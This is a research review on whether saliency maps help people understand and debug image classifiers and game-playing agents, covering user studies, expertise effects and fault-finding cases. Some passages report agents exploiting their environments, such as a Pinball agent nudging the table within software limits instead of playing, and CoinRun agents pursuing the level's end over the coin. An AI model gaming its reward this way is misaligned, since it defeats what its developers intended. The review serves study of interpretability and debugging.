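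The mathematical scores also did not consistently predict which pictures people would understand. One measure, deletion, removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how quickly the classifier's confidence in its answer falls. Better deletion scores were associated with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but the association was not significant for Grad-CAM. Several other measures had the opposite relationship to the one Kares and colleagues expected. These comparisons used only 12 categories, so they may not apply to other pictures. Colin and colleagues likewise found that better deletion scores did not make maps more useful.

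The experiment had no group without maps, so Grad-CAM may have been the most helpful of the three or just the least harmful. Participants' error rates were also unimpressive. The network, ResNet50, correctly labels roughly three-quarters of the pictures in its standard test set, so if the experiment's photos were typical, someone who always predicted a correct label would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

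Researchers still often rely on ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether maps contained enough information to understand a decision and whether the maps made them trust the classifier. Ratings can show which map people prefer, but Kares and colleagues found a difference in performance that did not appear in ratings.

### Which other factors mattered

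The type of map had less influence than Müller expected. It mattered most when people had to name an object from a few visible pieces of a photo. In experiments of this kind, Müller, Thoß and colleagues found in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that people could easily recognise indoor scenes and landscapes from the areas chosen by Grad-CAM, but not objects. XRAI, which highlights connected regions, had the opposite result. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) used a similar test with 43 people. These tests measure whether the highlighted areas are recognisable, not whether people learn how the classifier works.

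In ordinary tasks, even badly distorted maps often made little difference. For example, people estimating ages from photos of faces were about as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones, most likely because neither kind contained information they could use.

Results also depended on what researchers compared the maps with. Of the 25 studies that compared ordinary saliency maps with improved versions or other kinds of explanation, 19 found the ordinary maps worse. Müller warns that many of these researchers were presenting a new method and designed their experiments to show its advantages.

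Studies published since Müller's search have also had mixed results. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) concluded that Grad-CAM maps might help people's decision-making less than expected. A reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice did not make dermatologists more accurate. But Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that factory workers looking for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looking for lung lesions, did better with explainable AI than with AI that gave no explanation. The factory workers' median error rate was five times lower. So explanations can help people answer questions about an image, at least in some real jobs.

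### What carries over to agents

Müller's review did not cover video or interactive games. The closest study it included was Puri and colleagues' chess experiment, in which SARFA maps helped players choose moves but two other types of map made their choices worse.

People seem to expect sensible behaviour from agents as well as from image classifiers. Those who expected Pacman to go for the cherry made the same kind of mistake as those who expected a network to recognise an obvious cat. In both cases, a map could help most when the AI did something that people would not have done themselves. The distinction between where and what also fits the agent experiments, in which maps seemed to help people spot the hint pixels in *Breakout* but not identify a Pacman agent's goal.

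Müller found that maps help people with an AI's mistakes, but this has no simple equivalent for agents, because a single move is harder to check than a label. An agent may also competently pursue an unexpected goal, so a surprising move isn't necessarily a mistake.

An agent's actions are also harder to connect to a saliency map than a classifier's labels are. If a classifier labels an image "horse" and the map marks the horse's head, the viewer can see how the two are related, but an action such as "left" doesn't name an object in the picture.

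Video also provides less varied evidence than the same number of separate photos would. Colin and colleagues' participants studied 15 photos at their own pace. In a short Pacman clip, most decisions involve the same few objects in nearly the same positions, so the maps largely repeat one another.

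## How AI expertise and domain expertise change the benefit

Most participants in the studies so far were laypeople. Researchers have rarely tested whether radiologists, chess players or machine-learning engineers benefit more or less than laypeople from the same saliency maps. Of the 68 studies Müller covered in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, only one investigated domain expertise and two investigated AI expertise. Experts took part in about ten of the 68, but a study of experts alone can't show whether novices would have benefited more or less from the same maps.

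Studies of written messages, charts and spoken explanations also offer some evidence about how experts treat explanations in general, but their results may not apply to saliency maps.

### What AI expertise does to performance

In one of the two studies of AI expertise, Balayn and colleagues found that AI experts relied on saliency maps more than less experienced people did when looking for bugs. The other study, Nguyen's *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), tested whether the maps help people and an AI to classify images together. Overall, the maps helped no more than showing people similar pictures from the training set. When telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the AI alone. Müller reports that in a simple classification task, AI experts gained no more from the maps than laypeople did.

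AI expertise had little chance to matter in this task, because almost everyone can recognise everyday objects, and knowing how a gradient is computed does not make a teapot easier to recognise. Experts might still have an advantage if the question were about the classifier, for example whether it relies on snow in the background to identify a wolf.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured something closer to judgement. People gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Some suggestions came with an explanation, as text, a bar chart or highlighting.

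| What people did | With AI experience | Without AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one | 47.1% | 51.0% |

People with AI experience were less likely to switch their answers, whether the suggestion was good or bad. Most of this difference looks like a general reluctance to switch. If they had been better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, the gap between the two figures in their column would be much larger than in the other column, but it is 14.8 percentage points for people with experience and 10.8 for people without.

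The type of explanation that misled people most often also differed between the two groups. It was texts for people without AI experience (73.3% of cases) and bar charts for people with experience (59.0%). Each figure covers one type of explanation in one group, so it rests on only a fraction of the answers. Still, the pattern suggests that experience may change which explanations people believe too easily, rather than making them sceptical of all explanations. When the AI was right, highlighting was less persuasive than texts or bar charts.

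### What people with and without AI training report

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) gave an early hint that background matters, based on qualitative data from a case study. People familiar with the technical side of computing differed noticeably from others in how confident and understandable they found the same explanations. The paper proposed giving one explanation to two groups, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars, and comparing their reactions.

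In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. One robot's actions were accompanied by sentences that gave reasons, another's by sentences that gave no reasons, and the third's only by its Q-values, shown as unlabeled numbers.

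Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers. The researchers had not expected numbers that nobody could interpret to make people trust the robot more or think it more intelligent. Someone with AI training might guess that the numbers were Q-values, but would still need to know the units and the values of the rejected actions to learn much from them. These results describe how people saw the robots and don't show whether either group could predict what a robot would do.

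A saliency map also displays numbers without units, so people may place the same faith in it, although this experiment did not include one. Working with AI every day does not seem to prevent the problem, since Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much. *Sensible AI* (2022) suggests that one reason is that a background in machine learning gives people fixed expectations, which can lead them to use explanations too much or too little.

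Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and recordings. They chose people with many combinations of AI and birdwatching experience, from a beginner at both to people who worked with AI and had been birding for years. Each person saw mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, and opinions were most divided on heatmaps. Some found them intuitive, while one said "I hate those things". A common complaint was that the map was "just highlighting the bird".

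In the interviews, three of the seven people with little AI background complained that the heatmaps were coarse or uninformative, as did four of the eight with some and three of the five with a lot, which is hardly a trend. Knowledge of birds may have mattered more. Two of the seven beginning birders made this complaint, compared with eight of the 13 more experienced ones. With so few people, and no fixed question that everyone answered, this difference could easily be due to chance.

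People also didn't need AI training to notice the most basic limit of a heatmap, which is that it shows what was important but not why. An experienced birder who knew nothing about AI asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Training seems to have mattered more for doubts about faithfulness. The two people who questioned whether the explanations would reflect how Merlin really worked were both familiar with explainable AI, though their doubts were about other kinds of explanation, not the heatmaps.

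### Adding AI-written commentary

If the problem is that laypeople can't read these displays, a written guide should help them most. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people recruited online. Everyone saw seven visualisations twice, once without commentary and once with commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images. One was a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, and the others included charts and a text with highlighted words.

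People rated their understanding at 3.61 out of 5 without commentary and 3.96 with it. Trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding rose most with the heatmap, by 0.53 points from a low 3.37, but the gains did not differ significantly between the seven visualisations.

The more often people used explainable-AI tools, the less they gained. Each step up the frequency scale went with a gain in understanding about 0.16 points smaller and a gain in trust 0.13 points smaller. But people who used AI of any kind more often gained more trust from the commentary. "Experience with AI" is therefore too broad a category, because using a chatbot every day and reading saliency maps at work may affect people differently.

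Truss and colleagues offer three explanations for why people who often used explainable-AI tools gained less. Less experienced people may have had more room to improve, experienced people may already have understood the displays, or some participants may have been overconfident. The ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Frequent users tended to give higher ratings anyway, and 5 was the highest possible rating. Participants also didn't have to answer questions about what a visualisation meant, so a fluent text could have made them feel they understood it when they didn't.

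The commentary on the circuit board also told people that such heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a good reason to trust the system, but people could accept it without being able to read the heatmap. The measure of experience is also doubtful, because 59% of participants said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for an online panel, and some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

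### Chess players and radiologists

A person who knows the task can sometimes supply what a saliency map leaves out. Puri and colleagues gave chess players puzzles to solve with and without maps, and the players did much better with SARFA maps. On a good map of the bishop move to b6, a beginner would see four marked pieces, while an experienced player could recognise a protected bishop trapping a rook and a queen.

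But despite their knowledge, the players did worse with maps from two other methods than with no map. Müller explains that these maps marked too few or too many places on the board. The result suggests that skilled people cannot simply ignore a poor map.

Puri and colleagues did not compare stronger players with weaker ones, so their experiment can't show how the benefit changes with skill. A grandmaster who can solve a puzzle in a few seconds might gain nothing from a map of it. The experiment also tested whether maps help people play chess, not whether they help people understand the program. A map of a correct move works as a hint, which a player can use without learning when the program will make a mistake.

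Famiglini and colleagues (2024) ran the only study in the review that compared levels of domain expertise. They had radiologists diagnose bone fractures using saliency maps that varied in detail and use of colour. More expert radiologists were more accurate with detailed maps than with maps that marked broad areas. Less expert radiologists were more accurate with conventional heatmaps than with maps whose red or blue colouring depended on whether a fracture was present.

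This result suggests that experts and novices need different maps. A specialist who already knows which part of the bone to inspect may learn nothing from a large highlighted patch, but may be able to use a map that marks a fine line. The result doesn't show that either group gained more from having a map. The difference between the groups also needs to be tested directly, because an effect of about the same size can be statistically significant in one group and just miss significance in the other.

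### Gamers and a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues checked whether gaming experience helped people understand their strategy-game agent. They counted anyone with at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games as a gamer. In each group, they correlated being a gamer with the scores for describing the agent and predicting its moves.

| What people saw | Gamers | Others | Correlation with description score | Correlation with prediction score |
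|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 26 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Saliency maps | 21 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Reward bars | 24 | 8 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Both | 26 | 4 | −0.19 | −0.06 |

People without reward bars may have had to rely on what they knew about games, while the bars gave everyone the same information. If so, saliency maps were a poor substitute for gaming knowledge, because gamers kept most of their advantage when everyone had maps.

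The correlations are weak evidence for this, mainly because there were only five non-gamers, compared with 26 gamers. Judging from the published variances, the correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a gap of roughly 37 points between the two groups in the description score. If one of the five non-gamers had scored 50 points higher, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.32.

Anderson and colleagues report no significance tests for these figures. With 31 people in the group, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value from about 0.10 to 0.69, and one of 0.31 with a value from slightly below zero to 0.60. Chance could easily produce the difference between these two correlations, so there is no sign that saliency maps changed how much gaming experience mattered. The evidence is stronger for a difference between the groups with and without reward bars, where a rough calculation gives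 a p-value of about 0.01. But this is only one of many comparisons that someone could make after seeing the 16 correlations between two kinds of background and two scores in four groups.

Engineering students were more likely to be gamers (56 of 63) than the other participants were (41 of 61). Being an engineering student also correlated with the description score in a similar but weaker pattern, from 0.25 without explanations to −0.14 with reward bars. Gaming experience, an engineering background, or something else associated with them could explain these patterns.

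Gamers' knowledge did not help them predict the agent. They may have been better at putting a strategy into words. They may also have described what a sensible player would do, which would have earned points because the agent behaved sensibly in the ways the scoring key covered. Ten hours of play is also a low threshold for expertise, particularly as nobody had played this purpose-built game before.

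### Skilled players with a talking partner

A more recent experiment tested people with far more gaming experience, but it did not use saliency maps. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people make soup with an AI partner in a version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative kitchen game. Participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 84% played at least weekly. Fourteen people read the agent's current task, such as fetching an onion, as text, ten heard it spoken, and the other 14 received no explanations.

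Over four rounds of 80 seconds, people with explanations averaged 114 points and people without them 125 (p = 0.14). Those with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points a round compared with 4.6 (p = 0.09). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent, but the faster improvement may have been a recovery from a worse start. If both groups improved steadily, people with explanations began about 18 points behind and were still about four points behind in the last round.

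Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect any but large effects. It also had too few inexperienced players to test whether skill was the reason the messages did not help.

People who heard the agent announce its next task felt less of a bond with it (3.2 on a seven-point scale) than people who read the announcements (4.3) or had none (4.7). The agent could choose a new task at every step, so it often abandoned the one it had just announced. One participant noticed that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". People can catch this kind of mismatch because they can compare the announcement with what the agent does next. Even a skilled viewer is less likely to notice that a glow around an onion is misleading, because there is no announced task to check.

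Fernandes and Sardinha also summarise a *Minecraft* experiment by Paleja and colleagues (2021), which did compare novices with experts. Novices performed better when they saw short messages about what the agent was doing, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experts performed worse with explanations. People rated the agents with explanations more highly whether or not the explanations had helped. Paleja and colleagues classed people as novices or experts by how well they performed in the game, so "expert" here means someone good at this task, not someone with years of experience.

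### Do experts see the gaps, know it already or see what they expect?

Experts might benefit differently from saliency maps for at least three reasons. They may know what a map leaves out and allow for it. They may already have the information it offers. Or they may read their own theories into it.

There is little evidence that either kind of expertise lets people correct for a bad explanation. The people with AI experience who stuck to their right answers also stuck to their wrong ones. The chess players did worse with poor maps, and people with AI training trusted unlabelled numbers as readily as everyone else. AI expertise does seem to prompt some people to ask whether an explanation is faithful, as two of the Merlin users did, but even a specialist can't tell by looking at an overlay whether it would pass a test with a randomised network.

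The idea that experts already have what the map offers has better support, though most of the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. Short messages helped the *Minecraft* novices but not the experts, and gaming experience stopped mattering in the strategy game when people had reward bars. The idea would also explain why maps rarely help people name everyday objects, since people already recognize them. But experts can't already know everything a map might show. A chess player doesn't know which pieces mattered to a particular program, and the more expert radiologists still did better with one type of map than another. Domain expertise should make a map redundant only when the AI works much as the expert does.

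*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) sets out a version of the idea that people read their own theories into explanations. It proposes that people start by assuming that an AI will decide as they would themselves. They then compare its explanation with the one they would have given, and update their belief using Bayes' rule. If $d$ is a decision that the AI might make and $e$ is the explanation that the person sees, then

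$$P(d \mid e) \propto P(e \mid d)\,P(d)$$

Here $P(d)$ is the person's belief before seeing the explanation. $P(e \mid d)$ is higher the more closely the explanation resembles the one the person would expect for that decision. The theory is about classifiers, but the same reasoning can apply to an agent's goal. Suppose a map of a Pacman agent is twice as likely if the agent is fleeing a ghost as if it is hunting one. A novice who thought the two equally likely would now be 67% confident that it is fleeing. An experienced player who was 95% sure it was hunting would still give fleeing only about a 10% chance. Both have read the map correctly. The player's strong expectation helps if the agent plays like a person and hurts if it does not.

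On this theory, anyone can project their own beliefs onto an AI, and the main difference with experts is that their beliefs are stronger and more detailed. One participant in the strategy game described the agent's approach as "the sort of thinking I have seen in players". Others expected the agent to rescue its friends, as a good player might, but it had no such goal.

In the Merlin interviews, a participant with both AI and birding expertise looked at the heatmap for a photo of a marsh wren that the app had misidentified. The map did not highlight the features that distinguish wren species, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow, which is the kind of detail a novice would miss. The participant took this to explain the mistake. But Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's network, so the heatmap was a mock-up and contained no information about why the app had failed. The participant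 had used sound knowledge of wrens to form a convincing explanation that the map could not support.

That is a single case, and the interviews were not designed to test the idea. But it does show why an expert's comments on a map are weak evidence that the map helped. Someone who knows a subject well can find a reason for almost any pattern of highlighting.

### An experiment that could tell these apart

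To separate the three ideas, researchers would need to vary the agent and the map as well as the viewer. An ordinary Pacman agent, trained to score points, plays roughly as an experienced player would expect. The agent that Towers and colleagues trained to lose a life as fast as possible does not. Some viewers would see accurate maps of these agents, others would see maps taken from a different agent playing the same scenes, and a control group would see only the game. The ideas lead to different predictions for experts:

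| If experts... | Ordinary agent, accurate map | Odd agent, accurate map | Odd agent, false map |
|---|---|---|---|
| know what a map leaves out | Some gain | Large gain | Little harm, and lower confidence |
| already have what it offers | Little gain | Large gain | Harm, because what they know no longer helps |
| read their own theories into it | Little gain | Little gain, with errors that match good play | The same errors, with high confidence |

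An experiment with only an ordinary agent and an accurate map would miss most of these differences, and most existing studies have not included false maps. Participants should name the agent's goal and predict its moves in new scenes without a map, so that they can't score well just by reading the answer off the display. They should also state their confidence in each answer, to distinguish an expert who distrusts a false map from one who paid no attention to it.

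A study would need to vary AI and domain expertise independently. Kim and colleagues recruited people with different combinations of the two, but had only one to three people in each. Even with larger groups, existing experts and novices would differ in age, education and much else. Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning some of the knowledge at random. Half of the participants could take a short course on what saliency maps do and do not show, and half could practise an unfamiliar game for several hours. This would not give them the expertise built over a career, but if trained participants used the maps differently from untrained ones, the training would be the cause.

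Such an experiment would also have to be much larger than most so far. Suppose that individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Researchers would need about 70 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain from maps. They would need about 280, half of them experts, to have the same chance of detecting that experts gain 10 points more than novices.

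## Whether the maps help people find faults

Developers have reported that saliency maps helped them find faults in several agents, but they rarely checked a diagnosis by repairing the agent. Most controlled tests have used image classifiers rather than agents. In those tests, maps made people more doubtful about some defective models but seldom led them to reject one.

### The steps of debugging

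Debugging takes roughly five steps. The table follows a Pacman agent that keeps running into ghosts.

| Step | In the Pacman example | What a map can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agent loses its lives quickly | Little, because the score already reveals the problem |
| Locate | Its choices do not depend on nearby ghosts | The most, if the map is faithful |
| Find the cause | The reward, the network or the amount of training is at fault | A hint about where to look |
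| Repair | Change the reward and train again | Nothing |
| Check | See whether the new agent avoids ghosts | Some support, though new games are better evidence |

*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar cycle for ordinary software. A programmer forms a hypothesis about the bug, sets up and runs a test, and then either revises the hypothesis or applies a fix. The paper also distinguishes reactive debugging, which starts from a visible failure, from proactive debugging, which starts before anything has visibly gone wrong. A map may also help with the first step in proactive debugging. The *Breakout* agent that read the hint pixels scored well, so without something like a map, nobody would have had a reason to look for a fault.

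### Agents that ignored the ghosts

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues watched saliency videos of their agents playing four games. The agents never reached human scores in three of the games, but the *Pong* agent won more than 95% of the time.

| Game | What the map marked | What it left unmarked | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pacman* | Corridors | Ghosts and Pacman | The agent followed the cleared corridors to keep track of Pacman, and could not avoid ghosts |
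| *Frostbite*, a game of leaping between platforms | The goal at the top of the screen | The platform it should land on | The goal distracted it from the next jump |
| *Enduro*, a car race | Distant mountains | A nearby car | It steered by the mountains and neglected the traffic |
| *Pong* | Its own paddle | The approaching ball | It had learned a precise routine that beat one particular opponent |

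The researchers traced the problem furthest in the Pacman case. Because the maps did not mark the ghosts, they examined the rewards and noticed that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. They suggest that people can tell being caught is bad, but that the agent had too little information to learn this.

That is plausible, but other causes would produce the same map. The network may be unable to detect ghosts, or it may detect them and have learned no reason to react. These agents were also only partly trained, and being caught does eventually lower the score because a dead Pacman eats no more pellets, so more training might have fixed the problem. Each cause needs a different fix, and Greydanus and colleagues do not report trying any of them. The obvious test would have been to subtract points for being caught, train again, and see whether the map highlighted the ghosts and the agent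 survived longer.

The *Frostbite* and *Enduro* diagnoses have a similar gap. If the map is faithful, it shows that the mountains in *Enduro* affect the agent's choices, but not that they cause its bad driving. The agent might use the mountains sensibly to follow bends in the road and fail to notice cars for another reason. Training another agent on a version of the game without mountains would help to distinguish between these explanations.

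After watching plain video of the *Pong* agent, the researchers thought it was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. When they saw that the maps did not highlight the ball until after the winning shot, they concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and would not be robust. This prediction is useful and would be easy to test by changing the opponent or adding a little randomness to the ball's path, but they did neither. The agent's memory of earlier frames also weakens the argument.

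### A pinball trick and a tag on horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, drew LRP maps for an agent that played Atari's *Pinball* better than people do. During training, the maps narrowed to a few pixels around high-scoring switches and stopped highlighting the flippers. When the researchers looked closely at the games in which this happened, they found that the agent was nudging the table and never using its flippers. It nudged the ball into a switch four times to turn on a score multiplier, then kept nudging so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine shuts down, or "tilts", after a few hard shoves, but the agent had learned how much nudging the software allowed.

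The recordings support this reading better than any map could, because anyone can see that the flippers stay still. The map prompted someone to look, but counting how often the agent pressed each button would have done the same with almost no effort. Whether the trick is a fault depends on whether the developer wants a high score or an agent that plays pinball. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the agent to fail if someone updates the game to limit nudging, but they did not test this.

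They also followed the maps of *Breakout* agents through six training runs. Relevance moved first to the ball, then to the paddle and finally to the corners where the agents dug tunnels. The researchers describe this shift as strategy unfolding, relying on the maps and the visible play. Atrey and colleagues' experiment with the shifted wall is a reason not to conclude from such a pattern that an agent understands tunnels in general.

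Their best-tested example is an older type of image classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy. Its maps were brightest in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. The tags had gone unnoticed in a widely used set of 9,963 pictures. The researchers then edited pictures to confirm what the maps suggested, that the classifier was relying on the tag. When they cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on a second network, which relied on the horse and rider.

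The second network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object. The network accepted only square pictures, so they had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. They found the fault later with a method called SpRAy, which computes a map for every picture and groups similar maps. A clearly separate group suggests that the network has a separate way of reaching the same answer. One such group of aeroplane maps showed relevance along the borders. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

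These were experts in the method, looking at their own network, and they still needed a program to find a cue that was visible in many pictures. *Shared Interest* (2022) offers another way to sort large numbers of maps, by scoring how well the model's reasoning agrees with a person's and ranking the cases by that score. This could help a developer find the strangest few seconds of an agent's play. But someone would have to decide what matters in each frame, which is harder for a move in Pacman than for a picture of a horse.

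### Editing an agent to test a diagnosis

Hilton and colleagues (2020) tested their diagnoses more thoroughly in *Understanding RL Vision*. Their agent played *CoinRun*, in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels, dodges buzzsaws and enemies, and collects a coin at the end. It failed about one level in 200. The researchers stepped through some of these failures, highlighting the features that raised or lowered the agent's estimate of success. In one, a passing enemy hid a buzzsaw until it was too late to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was heading for dropped out of view. The agent had no memory, so it could not keep track of anything that left the screen.

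They also looked for mistakes that did not lead to failure. They calculated how much better or worse each action turned out than the agent's own estimate implied, examined the extreme cases, and used the highlights to locate the errors in the image. At one step, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network had apparently mistaken a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network had apparently mistaken the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

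To test whether they had read the highlights correctly, the researchers edited the network. Inside it, each position in the picture has a list of activations, and the display linked one direction in that list, $v$, to buzzsaws. They changed the next layer's weights so that it first multiplied each list by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ leaves a list unchanged. This removes whatever part of the list points along $v$ and keeps the rest. If the reading was right, the new agent should hit buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They tested each version on 10,000 levels.

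| Agent | Levels lost to buzzsaws | To enemies moving left | To enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The predicted failures rose sharply and the others hardly changed. This is the strongest check in any of the developers' reports, because a wrong reading would very probably have produced a different pattern. The rise in the last column may have happened because enemies can turn around.

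When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit had therefore caused only about 39% of the extra failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the display did not identify as buzzsaw detectors.

The edits made a good agent worse, and Hilton and colleagues say it is an open question whether editing can improve one. They explained three failures, and none of the explanations led to a fix, although they suggest giving the agent a memory.

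A larger fault is easy to miss in a display like this. In the original levels of *CoinRun*, the coin always sits at the end, so nothing in those levels can show whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. Highlights that mark the coin as favorable suggest that the agent has learned to reach the coin. But when researchers later put the coin elsewhere, agents trained on the game often ran past it to the end of the level.

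The display also worked least well for poorly trained agents, where a developer would need it most. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, and the two researchers who rated the displays judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed 99% of new levels, and the raters judged 84% of their features interpretable. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at, so Hilton and colleagues call the result illustrative. If it holds, poorly trained agents will tend to produce unreadable displays. A confusing display might be a warning sign, but it would not show a developer what to fix.

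### Judging defective classifiers

Developers publish the faults they find, so case reports reveal little about how often people look at a map and find nothing, or find a fault that isn't there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* with 54 people from a university, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog breed classifiers. For each classifier, they saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready it was to sell.

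One classifier was sound and the other four were faulty. The researchers had trained one of the four on random labels, reset the last layer of another, and given a third only breeds it had never seen. They had trained the fourth on images in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, so it could identify the breed from the background alone.

People rejected the first three firmly, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the maps as their reason. The classifier that relied on backgrounds was a harder case. The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so its predictions would have looked fine. These are the average ratings:

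| Type of map | Sound classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank image. With these maps, people rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the sound one. With the other two types of map, they rated it about 1.5 to 1.8 points lower, which suggests that maps can help when the predictions don't reveal the fault. For every type of map, most people said that the faulty classifier's map had not highlighted what they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the faulty classifier.

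Adebayo and colleagues had no group without maps, so they could not measure how much of the lower rating came from the maps. Seeing each breed of dog in its own landscape might have made people suspicious even without them. Adebayo and colleagues also wonder whether people would rely so heavily on the predictions in a task they knew less about.

Even a careful reader could not have found some bugs from the maps. The researchers took pictures that had the wrong label in the training set and compared maps from a network trained on the wrong label with maps from one trained on the right label. The two sets were very similar, scoring 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.

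### Cues that nobody has named

The backgrounds filled most of each dog picture and were obviously irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the developer does not know which cue to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

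They planted three cues in X-rays and dog pictures: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each went with one answer. For instance, hand X-rays of children before puberty carried the tag. To make sure that a network really relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures without it and counted how often the answer switched to the one that went with it:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

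Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for picture $x$, $x_{\text{cue}}$ is the same picture with the cue added, and $j$ is the answer tied to the cue. A network counted as faulty if it had a score above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and answer.

The researchers then scored how closely the maps of tagged pictures matched an ideal map that marked only the tag. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and two unrelated pictures score close to 0.

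| Task and type of map | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The maps of a faulty network marked the tag, as the first column shows, but so did the maps of a sound one. For dog breeds, the plain gradient marked the tag more strongly when the network did not use it. A tag has sharp edges and high contrast, which maps often trace regardless of what the network has learned. A bright tag would therefore give a developer little basis for deciding whether the network depended on it. The developer could find out by adding the tag to other pictures, as the score above requires, or by removing it.

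This only works once somebody suspects the tag. A faulty network's map can mark the tag only in pictures that contain it, so the developer has to be looking at those pictures. The horse tag appeared in about one horse picture in five, so ten random horse pictures would include at least one tag 89% of the time. If a cue appears in one picture in a hundred, ten random pictures would include it only about 10% of the time, and the developer would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. The odds are worse with video of an agent, because hundreds of neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

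A diffuse cue such as blur is even harder to find. All the maps in the study were poor at showing that a network relied on blur, even though the researchers knew that it did. Blur, like poor lighting, has no single location that a map can mark, and a highlighted background could mean that its colour, contents or sharpness matters. The aeroplane padding was also hard to spot, because a plain blue strip at the edge of a picture of the sky looks like more sky. The hint pixels in *Breakout* were easier to spot because they were separate from the play in every frame.

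Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the other. People saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it. These are the median ratings:

| What people saw | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
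|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

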